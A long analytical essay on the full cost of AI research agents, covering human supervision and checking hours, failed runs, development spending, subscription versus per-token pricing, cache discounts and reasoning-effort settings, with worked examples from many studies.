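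*CADAQUES* (2026), which describes software for planning experiments, proposes charging the costs of choosing an experiment and running it to the same budget. Most projects don't track the two together, but a reader can often make a rough estimate from a few details. *AI Scientists for Building Virtual-Cell Models* (2025) estimates that a run uses up to 80,000 input tokens and 400,000 output tokens, which would cost about $8 at the list price of Claude Opus 5.5. The run takes four to eight hours, most of it spent training a model. Even a single GPU at $2.50 an hour would cost $10 to $20, so the API bill is probably less than half the cost of a run.

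## How much human work do the figures leave out?

Few developers record how many hours people spend on an automated research project. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) give the fullest outside account in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They installed the first AI Scientist and counted their own time as well as the API bill. They paid OpenAI $42 for seven manuscripts, or $6 each, and estimated that each manuscript took about 3.5 hours of human work.

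### Thirty hours for seven manuscripts

The manuscripts were about reducing the energy use of recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. Baumgart, a third-year undergraduate, did the installation, coding and experiments. Setting up the system took about 5 hours, and writing the template for the experiments took another 15. The team spent about 10 more hours thinking up two example ideas, reading the outputs and refining the results.

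The 3.5 hours per manuscript comes from dividing 25 hours by seven manuscripts. The 25 hours cover the template and the last 10 hours but not the set-up, which brings the total to 30 hours, or 4.3 per manuscript. Leaving out the set-up is reasonable for someone who will use the system again, but anyone who stays on the same topic also has to make the template only once.

The system worked on twelve ideas, ten of its own and the two examples. Five failed because the coding assistant could not fix its errors. The system labeled all twelve ideas as new, although several were well-known techniques. Of the seven manuscripts, four contained wrong or invented numbers, and four had structural faults such as missing figures or a placeholder reading "Conclusions Here". One experiment was supposed to compare four values of a setting but used the same value throughout. Another manuscript claimed an energy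 saving because training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use had risen. Beel and colleagues compared the manuscripts to the work of a student rushing to finish an assignment, and the system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven.

Papoyan (2025), a student at the same university, later repeated the test in *AI Scientist in Practice*. Papoyan spent about 7 hours on set-up and got five papers from eight attempts, at about €9 each. The process still needed "careful supervision", but Papoyan doesn't say how many hours that took.

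Much stronger models have since replaced the version of GPT-4o that Beel and colleagues used. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports five consecutive projects by an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol. All five ended in a finished paper, and a second model reproduced the numbers in each first draft. The 2025 failure rate is therefore a poor guide to current systems. Beel and colleagues' record of hours is still useful because few later projects have one.

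### What the hours cost

Counting 3.5 hours of human work at $20 an hour, a plausible wage for a student, raises the cost of a manuscript from $6 to about $76. At a professional's rate of $119 an hour, the cost is about $420. The table shows how the total changes with the wage and the hours counted.

| Human work counted | Hours per manuscript | Total at $20 an hour | Total at $119 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
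| None | 0 | $6 | $6 |
| Example ideas, reading and refining | 1.4 | $35 | $180 |
| The same, plus the template | 3.5 | $76 | $420 |
| The same, plus set-up | 4.3 | $92 | $520 |

The assumed wage affects the total far more than the API bill does. The $6 bill would pay for 18 minutes of the undergraduate's time or 3 minutes of the professional's, so even a free model would barely change the total. A professional might work faster, but would have to finish in about 35 minutes to cost as little as the undergraduate.

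Adding labor also makes the system's cost advantage over people much smaller. Beel and colleagues estimate that an undergraduate would need 20 to 40 hours to write a comparable paper, which would cost $400 to $800 at $20 an hour. That is about 70 to 130 times the API bill, but only 5 to 11 times the cost with labor included. The advantage also depends on producing several papers, because Baumgart spent 20 hours on set-up and the template before the system wrote anything, and an undergraduate might write one paper by hand in that time.

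Two later projects also recorded human hours, and in both the labor would cost much more than the model. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (An, 2026) describes directing several models and agents to write and evaluate math questions in the style of the SAT, a US college entrance exam. The work took about 80 hours over ten days, including 42 hours to build and run the pipeline. The labor would cost $1,600 at $20 an hour or $9,520 at $119, compared with $62 in API charges plus subscriptions at $40 a month. An warns that the $62 is not the total cost of the research.

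Anthropic's *vibe physics*, an essay by the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz, describes the second project, in which he supervised Claude as it did the calculations for a theoretical physics paper and wrote the text. The project took two weeks, 270 sessions and 110 drafts. Claude processed about 27.5 million input tokens and generated 8.6 million output tokens, which would cost about $280 at the list price of Claude Opus 5.5 if none of the input came from the cache. Schwartz spent 50 to 60 hours supervising Claude. At $119 an hour, that is $5,950 to $7,140, more than twenty times the cost of the tokens.

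### Ten weeks of oversight

Supervision can also take a lot of time when the agent makes nearly all the decisions. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, one agent spent ten weeks redesigning an image-recognition neural network. It proposed a change, edited the code, submitted a training job and kept the change if the network improved. It tested about a hundred changes, using about 150 jobs and 2,400 GPU-hours.

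The token count is much less certain, because the team did not log tokens systematically and estimates "tens of millions" from its budget. That estimate may be too low if it is meant to include text reread from the cache, since a single session in *La Agente Óptima* used 56 million input tokens.

The team lists nine human interventions. Some were repairs, such as telling the agent to end its turn after submitting a job instead of repeatedly checking the queue. Others changed the course of the research. People gave the agent access to the literature, told it when progress had stalled, and supplied five example directions for the last phase. The agent tried all five in some form. The team does not say how long these interventions took.

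The one to two hours a day of watching for failures came on top of these interventions. The team doesn't say on how many days this was needed, but the ten weeks set a range:

50 weekdays × 1–2 hours = 50–100 hours

70 days × 1–2 hours = 70–140 hours

Overseeing the agent took between 50 and 140 hours if it was active throughout, and less if there were long breaks. Those 50 to 140 hours would cost $1,000 to $2,800 at $20 an hour, or about $6,000 to $17,000 at a professional wage of $119. The GPU time for all of the agent's experiments would cost $6,000 at $2.50 an hour, so oversight at the professional wage would cost at least as much as the experiments.

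The team makes "no claim that this loop is cheaper than a human researcher". It could not make the comparison because no human researcher worked on the same problem with the same computing budget. Even a full price for the ten weeks would not show how much a person could have achieved with 2,400 GPU-hours.

### Which work shrinks and which grows

Human work on these projects falls into five kinds, and they respond differently to reuse, better models and larger numbers of papers.

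| Kind of work | Recorded example | What reduces it | What increases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 20 hours for installation and a template (Beel and colleagues) | Reuse; systems that need no template | A new topic or new equipment |
| Choosing the question | 8 hours (An) | Letting the system choose within a broad area | More separate projects |
| Supervision | 50–140 hours (the ten-week project) | Better models; rules that prevent repeated failures | Longer runs |
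| Selection | No hours recorded | Reporting every result | More outputs |
| Checking | 8 hours, including interpretation (An) | Automatic reruns and reviews | More outputs; errors that are harder to see |

Of the human work, set-up time per manuscript falls fastest with reuse. Beel and colleagues spent 20 hours on installation and the template for seven manuscripts, or 2.9 hours per manuscript. If the same set-up had served 70 manuscripts, that figure would have fallen to 17 minutes. The other 1.4 hours per manuscript would have changed much less, because someone would still have had to read most of the outputs. At $20 an hour, that work alone costs $29 per manuscript, nearly five times the API bill.

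Research agents need less supervision with experience and with better models. *MatHarness* reports 16 human interventions in an agent's study of copper–zinc alloys. Four were technical corrections or constraints that the team turned into reusable instructions, and those problems did not recur. The other twelve were the initial specification, two changes of goal and nine decisions at points where the agent needed approval. A new project would probably need similar decisions. The record gives the number of interventions but not how long they took, so their cost cannot be calculated.

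Fujimura's five projects had almost no human supervision. A person entered an access key and opened a terminal, and a second agent did the rest, restarting the research agent when it hit usage limits and passing on an automated review. No person advised the research agent on its research. However, the projects followed 13 development runs, and the instructions were changed after each one. The research agent's final instructions were about 7,300 words long, not counting separate guides to choosing a question and reviewing a paper. Fujimura does not report how many hours this preparation took.

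Guiding the choice of question can take a person very little time and still have a large effect. Fujimura set the research area in one or two sentences and left the specific question to the agent. During development, one version of the instructions replaced computer science with a suggestion to look for problems in society that open data could help solve. In the next run, 14 of the agent's 15 proposed questions were about such problems, and none resembled those from the previous two runs. The agents' own choices were not very ambitious, and automated reviewers rated the novelty of the finished papers at 2.2 to 3.0 out of 5 on average.

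Selecting outputs takes more human work as their number grows. The developers of the AI Scientist, for example, picked three workshop papers from 37 drafts. Fujimura avoided selection by reporting every run, which makes the results easier to interpret but leaves readers who want only the best paper to find it themselves.

Checking is the hardest kind of human work to reduce, because every paper needs it. If a professional spent just one hour checking each $6 manuscript, a hundred manuscripts would cost $11,900 to check, compared with $600 for the model calls. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (2026) calls this work "invisible labor", since someone has to verify every citation, derivation and line of code that might be wrong. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) recommends that reports of resource use include hidden human corrections where feasible.

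A low number of checking hours may just mean that people checked little. An spent 8 hours on quality control and interpretation in a project that produced about 2,100 new questions. Reading them all in that time would have allowed less than 14 seconds for each. An checked samples instead, and two language models scored the full set.

Automated reviewers can take over some of this work. In Fujimura's projects, a reviewing model took 20 to 73 minutes per draft and found 40 problems in all. The main ones concerned how the agent had interpreted its results, not how it had run the experiments. In one draft, the agent reported that satellite data improved the matching of similar wetlands, but it rewrote this conclusion after the reviewing model pointed out that scrambled data had produced equally large changes. The model did not review the revised papers, and Fujimura was still planning a human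 evaluation. Until that is done, we don't know how many hours it takes to establish that the five papers are sound.

### Human projects have overhead too

A defender of the low figures can reply that cost estimates for human research leave out this work too. The estimate of 20 to 40 hours for an undergraduate's paper doesn't include the time a teacher would spend suggesting the topic, answering questions and reading drafts, or the unpaid work of peer reviewers. On this view, counting supervision and checking only for the AI system makes it look too expensive.

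Papers written by people also need supervision and checking, so a fair comparison adds that work to both sides. Suppose an undergraduate spends 30 hours on a paper at $20 an hour, for a total of $600, and a system produces a similar paper for $6. The undergraduate's paper costs a hundred times as much. If a professional then spends five hours at $119 an hour supervising and checking each paper, the totals become $1,195 and $601, and the undergraduate's paper costs about twice as much. The saving is $594 in both cases. A laboratory deciding whether to use the system can therefore ignore work that would be the same either way, but anyone claiming that research has become a hundred times cheaper has to count it.

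Comparisons that count people's time on both sides tend to give more modest ratios. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) describes researchers using a coding agent to reproduce published computing experiments. They counted the time they spent reviewing code, fixing errors and giving the agent new instructions, and estimated that the work took between a sixth and a quarter of the usual effort, plus about $34 in API charges. They present the estimate only as a rough indication because they judged the usual effort from memory of similar past work.

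The overhead may not be equal, either. Schwartz estimates that without AI, the physics paper would have taken 3 to 5 months alone or 1 to 2 years with a graduate student, so supervising Claude for 50 to 60 hours probably saved a lot of time. But some of the time a professor spends on a student's project trains a researcher who will need less help with the next one. An AI system can keep written instructions from one project to the next, as *MatHarness* does, but the laboratory doesn't gain a person who can check the system's work.

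## Are failed runs and development work counted?

Usually only in part. Most published figures cover the runs that the developers chose to report, and when many runs fail, the price of a run says little about the price of a usable result. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, give the basic correction. If a run costs c and succeeds with probability p, someone who keeps trying until a run succeeds will need 1/p runs on average, so

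cost per success = c / p

A $10 run that succeeds a quarter of the time costs $40 per success. If the success rate p is zero, the cost per success is infinite. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that lessons from one failure don't make the next attempt more likely to work.

It also assumes that recognizing a failure costs nothing. That is nearly true of a proof that a computer can check, but most research results need a person or another experiment. If checking costs v for every output, good or bad, then

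cost per success = (c + v) / p

Suppose one agent costs $1 per run and succeeds 10% of the time, while another costs $20 per run and succeeds 80% of the time.

| Cost of checking one output | Cheap agent, per success | Expensive agent, per success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 | $25 |
| $1 | $20 | $26 |
| $119 (one hour of a professional's time) | $1,200 | $174 |

The cheap agent loses its cost advantage once a check costs more than about $1.71, because its user has to check ten outputs to find a good one. If each check takes a professional an hour, checking makes up 99% of the cheap agent's total cost.

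Erol and colleagues apply the same formula to human experts and assume the experts are almost always right. This assumption is reasonable for the exam-style questions they studied, but less so for research. *The second half of harness design* (2026) cites an estimate that the United States spends about $28 billion a year on preclinical research that others cannot reproduce. A fair comparison of research costs would divide the human cost by a success rate too.

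### How much money goes on failures?

Failed runs can take most of the budget. *AutoformBench* (2026) tested nine models on 341 tasks in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and spent $125,606 on 3,069 runs. The 1,369 unsuccessful runs accounted for 61.8% of that. The 1,700 successful runs cost an average of $28 each, but including the failed runs raises the cost per success to about $74.

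Dividing the $28 cost of a successful run by the 55% success rate gives $51, which is too low because failed runs cost about $57 each, twice as much as successful ones. This may be because an agent can stop once it has found a proof. The c in the formula must therefore be the average cost of all runs, including failed ones. *SkillJuror* (2026), a study of the written instructions that agents use, calculates its cost per pass this way, by dividing the total spending on all attempts by the number of passes.

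About $29,900 of the *AutoformBench* spending went to 59 tasks that no model solved. Those tasks have no cost per success, and leaving them out of a report would make the rest look cheaper.

Failed runs also use up experiments. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on simulated versions of real laboratories, the median failing run used 91% of its experiment budget and the median passing run used 99%. On the tasks where experiments counted against a budget, there were 479 failures and 160 passes, so each pass took very roughly 3.7 full budgets, including the failed runs.

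*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) argues that such spending isn't necessarily wasted. In a collection of 24,008 agent runs from METR, an organization that tests AI models, runs that missed the target score accounted for 90.2% of the dollar cost. Those runs can rule out bad approaches, and by this argument they are wasted only if the next agent has no record of them and repeats the same mistakes. This is a good reason to keep records, and it means p may rise over a series of attempts. But the earlier failures still cost money, so they belong in the total.

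### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Luna

*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) tested ten agents on six research campaigns in biology, chemistry and materials science. In each campaign, the agent receives some measured examples and orders a fixed number of new measurements over three or four rounds. It then submits a program that predicts how well other designs will perform. Software stands in for the laboratory, looking up results from published experiments or, in one campaign, estimating them with a model.

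To pass, an agent had to find enough good designs among those it measured, and its program had to rank unseen designs well enough. One campaign concerned catalysts for the oxygen-evolution reaction, which is part of splitting water. The agent could measure 192 of 3,419 metal-oxide compositions and had to find at least 55 of the best ones, counting at most 28 from any one of four groups. Its program then had to rank 5,039 compositions that were more complex and that the agent could not measure. Across all campaigns, agents passed 51 of 180 trials, and nearly half of the failures met one requirement but not the other.

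Each agent attempted each campaign three times. The following costs per pass for two OpenAI models come from Wen and Liu's results and include failed trials.

| Campaign | Astra passes | Astra cost per pass | Luna passes | Luna cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-cutting enzymes | 3 of 3 | $18.89 | 1 of 3 | $1.63 |
| Lead sensors | 2 of 3 | $11.46 | 2 of 3 | $0.39 |
| Propylene catalysts | 1 of 3 | $16.92 | 1 of 3 | $1.37 |
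| Reaction conditions | 3 of 3 | $13.63 | 1 of 3 | $1.11 |
| Oxygen-evolution catalysts | 3 of 3 | $9.27 | 0 of 3 | None |
| Magnetic alloys | 1 of 3 | $25.00 | 0 of 3 | None |
| All | 13 of 18 | $14.63 | 5 of 18 | $1.38 |

The GPT-6 Astra runs cost $190.22 in total and the GPT-5.6 Luna runs $6.91. Luna's cost per pass was $1.38, less than a tenth of Astra's. That figure doesn't help someone who needs an oxygen-evolution catalyst, because Luna spent $0.99 on that campaign and never passed, and if it can't do the task, more runs would only add to the cost. Luna found enough good compositions each time, but its programs reached only 49% to 78% of the required ranking score.

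Luna's three failures don't prove that it can't pass this campaign. At 33 cents per trial, it would match Astra's cost per pass here if it succeeded once in 28 trials. GPT-5.6 Terra, a third OpenAI model, also passed all three trials and was cheaper than Astra, at $2.16 per pass. The average over six campaigns is therefore a poor guide to any one of them.

Luna's overall advantage also depends on checking and experiments being free. The benchmark's scoring program has the hidden measurements, so it can immediately check whether a trial has passed. A scientist with a new problem has no such program. If checking or laboratory work added $6 to every trial, the price of about three minutes of a professional's time, Luna and Astra would both cost about $23 per pass. With an hour of checking per trial, a pass would cost about $179 with Astra and $430 with Luna.

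Measurements have the same effect. Each agent used 2,766 of them across the 18 trials, so Luna's advantage would disappear at a price of about four cents per measurement, which is less than most real laboratory measurements cost.

The ranking can change again if a model has to succeed every time rather than once. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol was the cheapest per successful attempt, at $0.127, and Astra ranked eighth. When the total cost was divided by the number of tasks a model completed in all 20 trials, Sol fell to third and Astra rose to second, at $7.45. The first measure is enough for a researcher looking for one good catalyst, but a laboratory that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs something closer to the second.

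### What The Little Scientist cost to develop

Developers rarely report what they spent before their system worked. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) is an exception. Smith, an independent researcher, built an agent that writes and tests algorithms for finding short DNA patterns where proteins bind, and logged the tokens for every phase of the search. The agent's best algorithm outperformed STREME, a standard tool, and ran 11 times faster.

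| Phase | Agent runs | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 1,588 | 97.6 million | 43% |
| Second agent, for new directions | 63 | 33.5 million | 15% |
| Final search | 500 | 97.9 million | 43% |
| Total | 2,151 | 229.0 million | 100% |

The first search stalled after 49 runs in a row without an improvement. The agent had been optimizing its score on artificial data, a score that did not match real performance well, and the software had been deleting detailed test results before the agent could read them. Smith spent the next four weeks fixing these and other problems, and the token count doesn't include that time.

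Based on the final search, Smith estimates that a new field would take about 100 million tokens and two weeks. Reporting only that search would have accurately shown what one more field would take, but it would have left out 57% of the tokens used.

Smith also writes that the best score came at run 52, after 10.2 million tokens. This may mix up agent runs with the 64 versions of the algorithm that the final search tested, because the dated scores put the best version on the last day of the search. If so, finding it took nearly all of the 97.9 million tokens.

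The dollar figure is less certain. Smith used GLM-4.7 through a subscription and estimates that the search would cost "a few hundred dollars" at pay-per-token rates, plus $21 for a server. Z.ai, which makes the model, charges $0.60 per million tokens of new input, $0.11 for cached input and $2.20 for output. At those rates, the 229 million tokens would cost $137 if all were new input, or about $152 if 4% were output, the share Smith found in later runs of the full system.

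That figure may still be too low, because in those later runs the model also read about 2.5 tokens from the cache for every token counted. At the same ratio, cache reads would add $63 to the cost of the original search, for a total of about $215. "A few hundred dollars" is therefore somewhat high but the right order of magnitude.

The 229 million tokens are also a small part of the study's total. After the search, Smith ran ten versions of the system ten times each to test which parts mattered. The runs of the four versions with reported token counts total about 2.05 billion tokens, nine times as many as the search.

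They also showed that much of the system was unnecessary. The full version, which made the agent write hypotheses and predictions, used 111 million tokens per run. The simplest version gave the model little more than the problem and its last attempt, and used 6.9 million. The best algorithms from the two versions scored almost the same on separate test data, at 0.877 and 0.874. A search in a new field might therefore need far fewer than 100 million tokens, although someone would still have to build a reliable test, which the first search lacked.

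### Pilots, broken runs and the best result

A paper can report the cost of failed runs and development work briefly, as *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) does. In the study, one copy of a language model asked yes-or-no questions to work out which Wikipedia paragraph a second copy was holding. Six models played 408 games for $363.15. Below that total, the cost table lists about $47 for a discarded set of games, $1 for an abandoned pilot with another model, and $20 for other pilots and debugging. These raise the total by 19%, to about $431.

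A software error caused the discarded games. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash sometimes reached its length limit before finishing its reply. Potash's program was supposed to reject such replies, but it checked for the label that Anthropic uses for them, and Google's is in capital letters. In 33 of 68 games, the program therefore treated fragments of unfinished reasoning as moves. Gemini lost all eight games with the largest set of paragraphs. When Potash repeated those games with a lower reasoning setting, Gemini won six.

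Gemini's published cost is $0.39 per win. Including the discarded games would raise it to about $1.24 and move Gemini from second cheapest to third. The higher figure would be unfair for comparing models, since the main fault was in Potash's program, but the $47 was still part of the cost of the study. Listing it separately lets readers use whichever figure suits their question. Errors that users will also face, such as crashes and timeouts, belong in the cost per success.

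A developer who omits failed runs lowers the reported total cost and may also raise the apparent success rate. Counting weak outputs as successes has a similar effect. Lu and colleagues (2024), for example, counted some unfinished papers as completed.

Reporting only the best run can be even more misleading. The highest score on separate test data in Smith's study was 0.882, from a version built on another team's search software. Smith also reports that two more runs of the same version scored 0.805 and 0.702, and concludes that the best score did not replicate. Quoting 0.882 with the price of one run would leave out two of the three runs. The same problem affects the best of about 150 methods in the August alignment study.

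### When does development cost stop mattering?

The argument for leaving out development costs is that developers pay them only once. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) separate the fixed cost of designing an agent from the variable cost of running it. In one experiment, they paid upfront to find shorter prompts for agents that answer questions from Wikipedia. This cut the variable cost by 53% with one model and 41% with another, at similar accuracy. The savings covered the extra design cost after 1,350 questions. They call such a fixed cost insignificant for an agent used thousands of times, and note that some agents may run millions of times.

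This is right for a system that does the same kind of task again and again. If development costs D and each project costs m to run, the full cost per project over n projects is

m + D / n

Development falls to a tenth of the total after 9D/m projects, where D is the number of tokens or dollars used for development and m is the number used per project. Counting only tokens, The Little Scientist used 131 million for development and 98 million per project, so 13 projects would be enough. A system that cost $40,000 to develop and $500 per project to run would need 720 projects.

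Few research systems have a record of that many projects, and a system can go out of date quickly. The first AI Scientist's topic-specific templates became unnecessary after eight months, when the second version worked without them. Better models can also make earlier work on prompts and workflows unnecessary.

Some development work also has to be repeated for every new topic. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) identifies labor as the largest cost of its agents, although no meter records it. Someone has to write and calibrate a separate checking program for each new type of task, and had to do so before the first usable comparison. This work belongs in m, no matter how many projects the system completes.

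Smith has released the system's code, so another researcher can start from it without paying for the 131 million tokens used to build it. A laboratory that builds its own system will probably pay for a stalled first search too.

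## Why can the same tokens have several prices?

The same token log can give cost totals that differ tenfold or more, even though software records the tokens and providers publish their prices. The total depends on how the user pays, which price list applies and how the calculation treats text the model has already read.

The clearest case is Theo, a team of Claude agents that translates research mathematics into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, *Beyond the Library*, 2026). Theo formalized the main theorems of seven papers, along with the definitions and proofs they needed, and found a gap in one published proof. The researchers paid about $1,200 for six months of a $200-a-month subscription. At Anthropic's list prices, the usage logged for the seven papers would have cost $13,681.

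### What the two figures measure

This team paid $1,200, which is a useful figure for a researcher who is considering the same plan and can work within its usage limits. The figure doesn't scale, though, because a laboratory that wanted all seven papers within two weeks would probably need several plans or have to pay by the token.

Flat fees also don't show how much the papers differed. The first five took about five months of the subscription, an average of $200 per paper, and the last two took one month, an average of $100. At list prices, the papers ranged from $438 to $4,527 each.

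A customer paying by the token would have owed the $13,681. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues write that the gap of about $12,500 between this and the flat fee "is about pricing, not compute". The gap doesn't measure Anthropic's loss on this customer, because neither figure shows what Anthropic spent on running the models. A list price may include a profit margin of unknown size, and a flat fee has to cover heavy and light users together.

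The ratio of list price to subscription fees varies. For the seven papers, list prices came to about eleven times the fees. In a test on 32 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, the same system used about $150 of its subscription over three weeks. The list price was $939, about six times as much. Gusev and Bernal Neira paid $800 to run their theory swarms and valued the usage at more than $15,000, nearly nineteen times as much.

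Mixing the two kinds of figure can change a ranking. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues compare Theo's cost of about $5 per Putnam problem with those of other systems, many of which they estimated from list prices or GPU rental rates. At $5, Theo is the cheapest of the agent systems with a known cost. At list prices, it costs $29, more than AxProverBase ($12.60) and one version of a system called Aleph ($23). Theo would still look like good value, since it solved all 32 problems in its sample, while AxProverBase solved 54% of the full set and that version of Aleph solved 74%. Another version of Aleph solved 95% at $54 per problem.

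The log can also contain duplicate records. For one of the seven papers, the software had stored 8,514 records of 3,804 distinct messages. Pricing every record would have given $1,141 instead of the correct $438. The team describes removing duplicates only for this paper. If the other six logs had the same proportion of duplicates and nobody removed them, the $13,681 total should be about $5,500.

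### Repricing the seven papers

Anyone with token counts can recalculate a cost from a different price list. Theo's seven papers used 11.0 million uncached input tokens, 49.7 million output tokens and 14.7 billion cache reads. At the October 2026 list prices of Claude Opus 5.5, these would cost

(11.0 × $4) + (49.7 × $20) + (14,700 × $0.20) ≈ $3,980

This figure can't be compared directly with the published total of $13,681, which also includes cache writes that the team left out of its token table. At the August prices for Claude Opus 4.8, the model used for most of the work, the three listed types of token cost about $8,650. The newer prices reduce that by 54%. Input and output became only 20% cheaper, but cache reads, which had made up 85% of the $8,650, became 60% cheaper.

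The other $5,000 or so of the published total is mostly cache writes. If it were entirely cache writes by Opus 4.8, it would fall by 20%, and the repriced total would be about $8,000. The real figure would differ somewhat because small parts of two runs used Claude models with different prices.

| How the cost is calculated | Cost of the seven papers |
|---|---|
| Subscription fees | About $1,200 |
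| Three listed token types, Opus 5.5 prices | $3,980 |
| Three listed token types, Opus 4.8 prices | $8,650 |
| All logged usage, August prices | $13,681 |
| Three listed token types, Opus 4.8 prices, no cache discount | $74,800 |

The $3,980 shows the effect of a new price list. It does not correct the published figure, because the August prices were the right ones for the models that did the work. Opus 5.5 would also have produced different tokens. It might have found a proof in fewer attempts, reasoned for longer, or got stuck on a different lemma. Only running the project again would show what it costs with the newer model.

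### With and without the cache discount

The last row of the table prices all reread text as if it were new. No customer would have paid the resulting $74,800, but many published costs use this method. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) reports every cost with and without the discount for reread text, and describes the undiscounted figure as the usual one in the literature. For its main agent, which ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the undiscounted cost was eleven times what the team paid.

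The size of the effect depends on how much text the model rereads and how large the discount is. If a share *s* of the input comes from the cache, and the provider charges a fraction *d* of the normal price for it, then

discounted input cost = undiscounted input cost × (1 − *s* + *s* × *d*)

If 90% of the input is cached and billed at a tenth of the normal price, the input costs 19% of the undiscounted amount, excluding the extra charge for cache writes.

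Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, tested nine agents that use a web browser on behalf of simulated users, and calculated costs without the discount for cached input. The eight agents with a list price cost a total of $4,737, or $1.60 per task attempt. Across all nine, 68% of input tokens were cached, and Li and colleagues say the billed cost is lower. They left out the discount to make the models comparable, which makes some sense because the share of cached text depends on the setup as well as the model.

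Cache discounts differ between models. Tambi and colleagues list October prices at which a cache read costs about 2% of the normal input price on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 5% on Claude Opus 5.5 and 25% on Grok 4.7. In *PersonaCUABench*, Grok 4.6 appears cheaper than Opus 5.5, at $810 against $897. If both had 68% of their input cached, and Grok 4.6 had the same discount as Grok 4.7, Grok would cost about $405 and Opus about $343. Opus would cost up to $411 if it also wrote all its new input to the cache. Grok's apparent price advantage could therefore disappear or reverse.

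In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot at a cost of $7.82 per episode. The same tokens would have cost about $38 without the discount on cached text. Even with the discount, cached text made up 44% to 71% of the cost in the three setups tested.

The price per token can also depend on the length of each request. OpenAI doubles its input price for GPT-6 Astra and raises its output price by half when a request exceeds 272,000 input tokens. None of the robot episodes reached that limit, but an agent with a long history could, and you couldn't tell from the project's total token count.

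### Effort settings

Many models let the user choose how much reasoning the model does before answering. This choice changes the number of tokens used, so two runs of the same model on the same task at the same prices can have very different costs.

Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran Kimi K3 on five programming tasks 2,700 times in total, varying the effort level (low, high or maximum) and the amount of detail in the task description. Maximum effort cost 3.6 to 6.5 times as much as low effort, depending on the task. The average run cost about 12 cents at low effort and 56 cents at maximum.

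On four of the five tasks, the agent succeeded in at least 98% of runs across the three settings, so spending more on reasoning could hardly have raised the success rate. It may help more on harder research problems. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), which compares reasoning costs across several kinds of task, also finds that higher settings often bring only small gains in accuracy. When GPT-5.5 answered difficult science questions, reasoning accounted for 77% of the cost of generated text at high effort and 86% at the next setting up.

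Reasoning is expensive because providers bill it as output. In Smékal's runs, output was only 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost. Theo's output cost about $1,240 at Opus 4.8 prices, or 9% of the $13,681 total, and most of the rest went to rereading and storing text. Doubling the output price would have raised Smékal's bill by about half and Theo's by about a tenth.

The wording of the task affected the cost less than the effort setting did. Cutting a full description down to a short statement of the user's need raised the cost by an estimated 30% (plausible range 5% to 59%). The cost also varied between identical runs, typically by a factor of about 1.3 in either direction.

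For someone planning a project, a trial run may be more useful than repricing somebody else's run. Smékal tried to predict what a new task would cost under different descriptions and effort settings. Predictions based only on results from other tasks had a typical error of 161%. After one trial run on the new task, which cost 11 cents, the error fell to 36%. All five tasks were short programming jobs, so it is unknown whether this works for research projects that last days.

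### How prices and token use have changed

The price per token at equal performance fell by more than a factor of ten between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Spending per task does not necessarily fall with it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running the leading models on a fixed set of tests rose by roughly 3 to 18 times a year.

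The price per token can fall while the cost of the best results rises, because the best models use far more tokens. In an example from *The Price of Progress*, if the price per token falls tenfold but a slightly better result takes a hundred times as much computing, the better result costs ten times as much. *OckBench* (2025), a test of how efficiently models reason, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the outputs of reasoning models were growing about fivefold a year. A research team can expect its costs to fall if it keeps using an old model for the same work, but they may rise if it always switches to the best model.

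The price of cache reads can also change while the input price stays the same. Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, both cost $10 per million input tokens, but Anthropic charges $0.25 per million for cache reads on Fable 5.1, compared with $1.00 on Fable 5 in August. That difference alone would save about $11,000 for an agent that reads as much from the cache as Theo did.

The categories that providers charge for separately also change. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), a study of caching in long agent sessions, lists no separate charge for cache writes on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in January 2026. By October, OpenAI was charging $2.50 per million tokens for cache writes on GPT-6.1 Sol. Researchers using an OpenAI model in January had no financial reason to record cache writes, so a reader today may not be able to calculate exactly what their work would cost at current prices.

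A dollar figure therefore goes out of date whenever the price list changes. A token count doesn't depend on prices, but it applies only to the model that did the work. In *PersonaCUABench*, GPT-6 Astra used 111 million input tokens, while Qwen 3.8 27B used 404 million on the same tasks. Combining one model's token count with the other's price would make the input cost wrong by a factor of about 3.6.

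The same text can be a different number of tokens for different models. Each provider has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and some add their own formatting to each message. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the same questions produced different input token counts on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tokenizer can also change within one family of models, as it did when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. The April alignment study used Opus 4.6 agents and the August one used Opus 4.8 agents, so even full token counts from the two studies would not be strictly comparable.

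### What a paper has to report

For others to reprice a project, a paper needs to report at least the exact version of each model used, each model's token counts by type, the date of the prices and the billing method. Anyone repeating the work, rather than just repricing it, also needs the effort setting to get a similar number of tokens.

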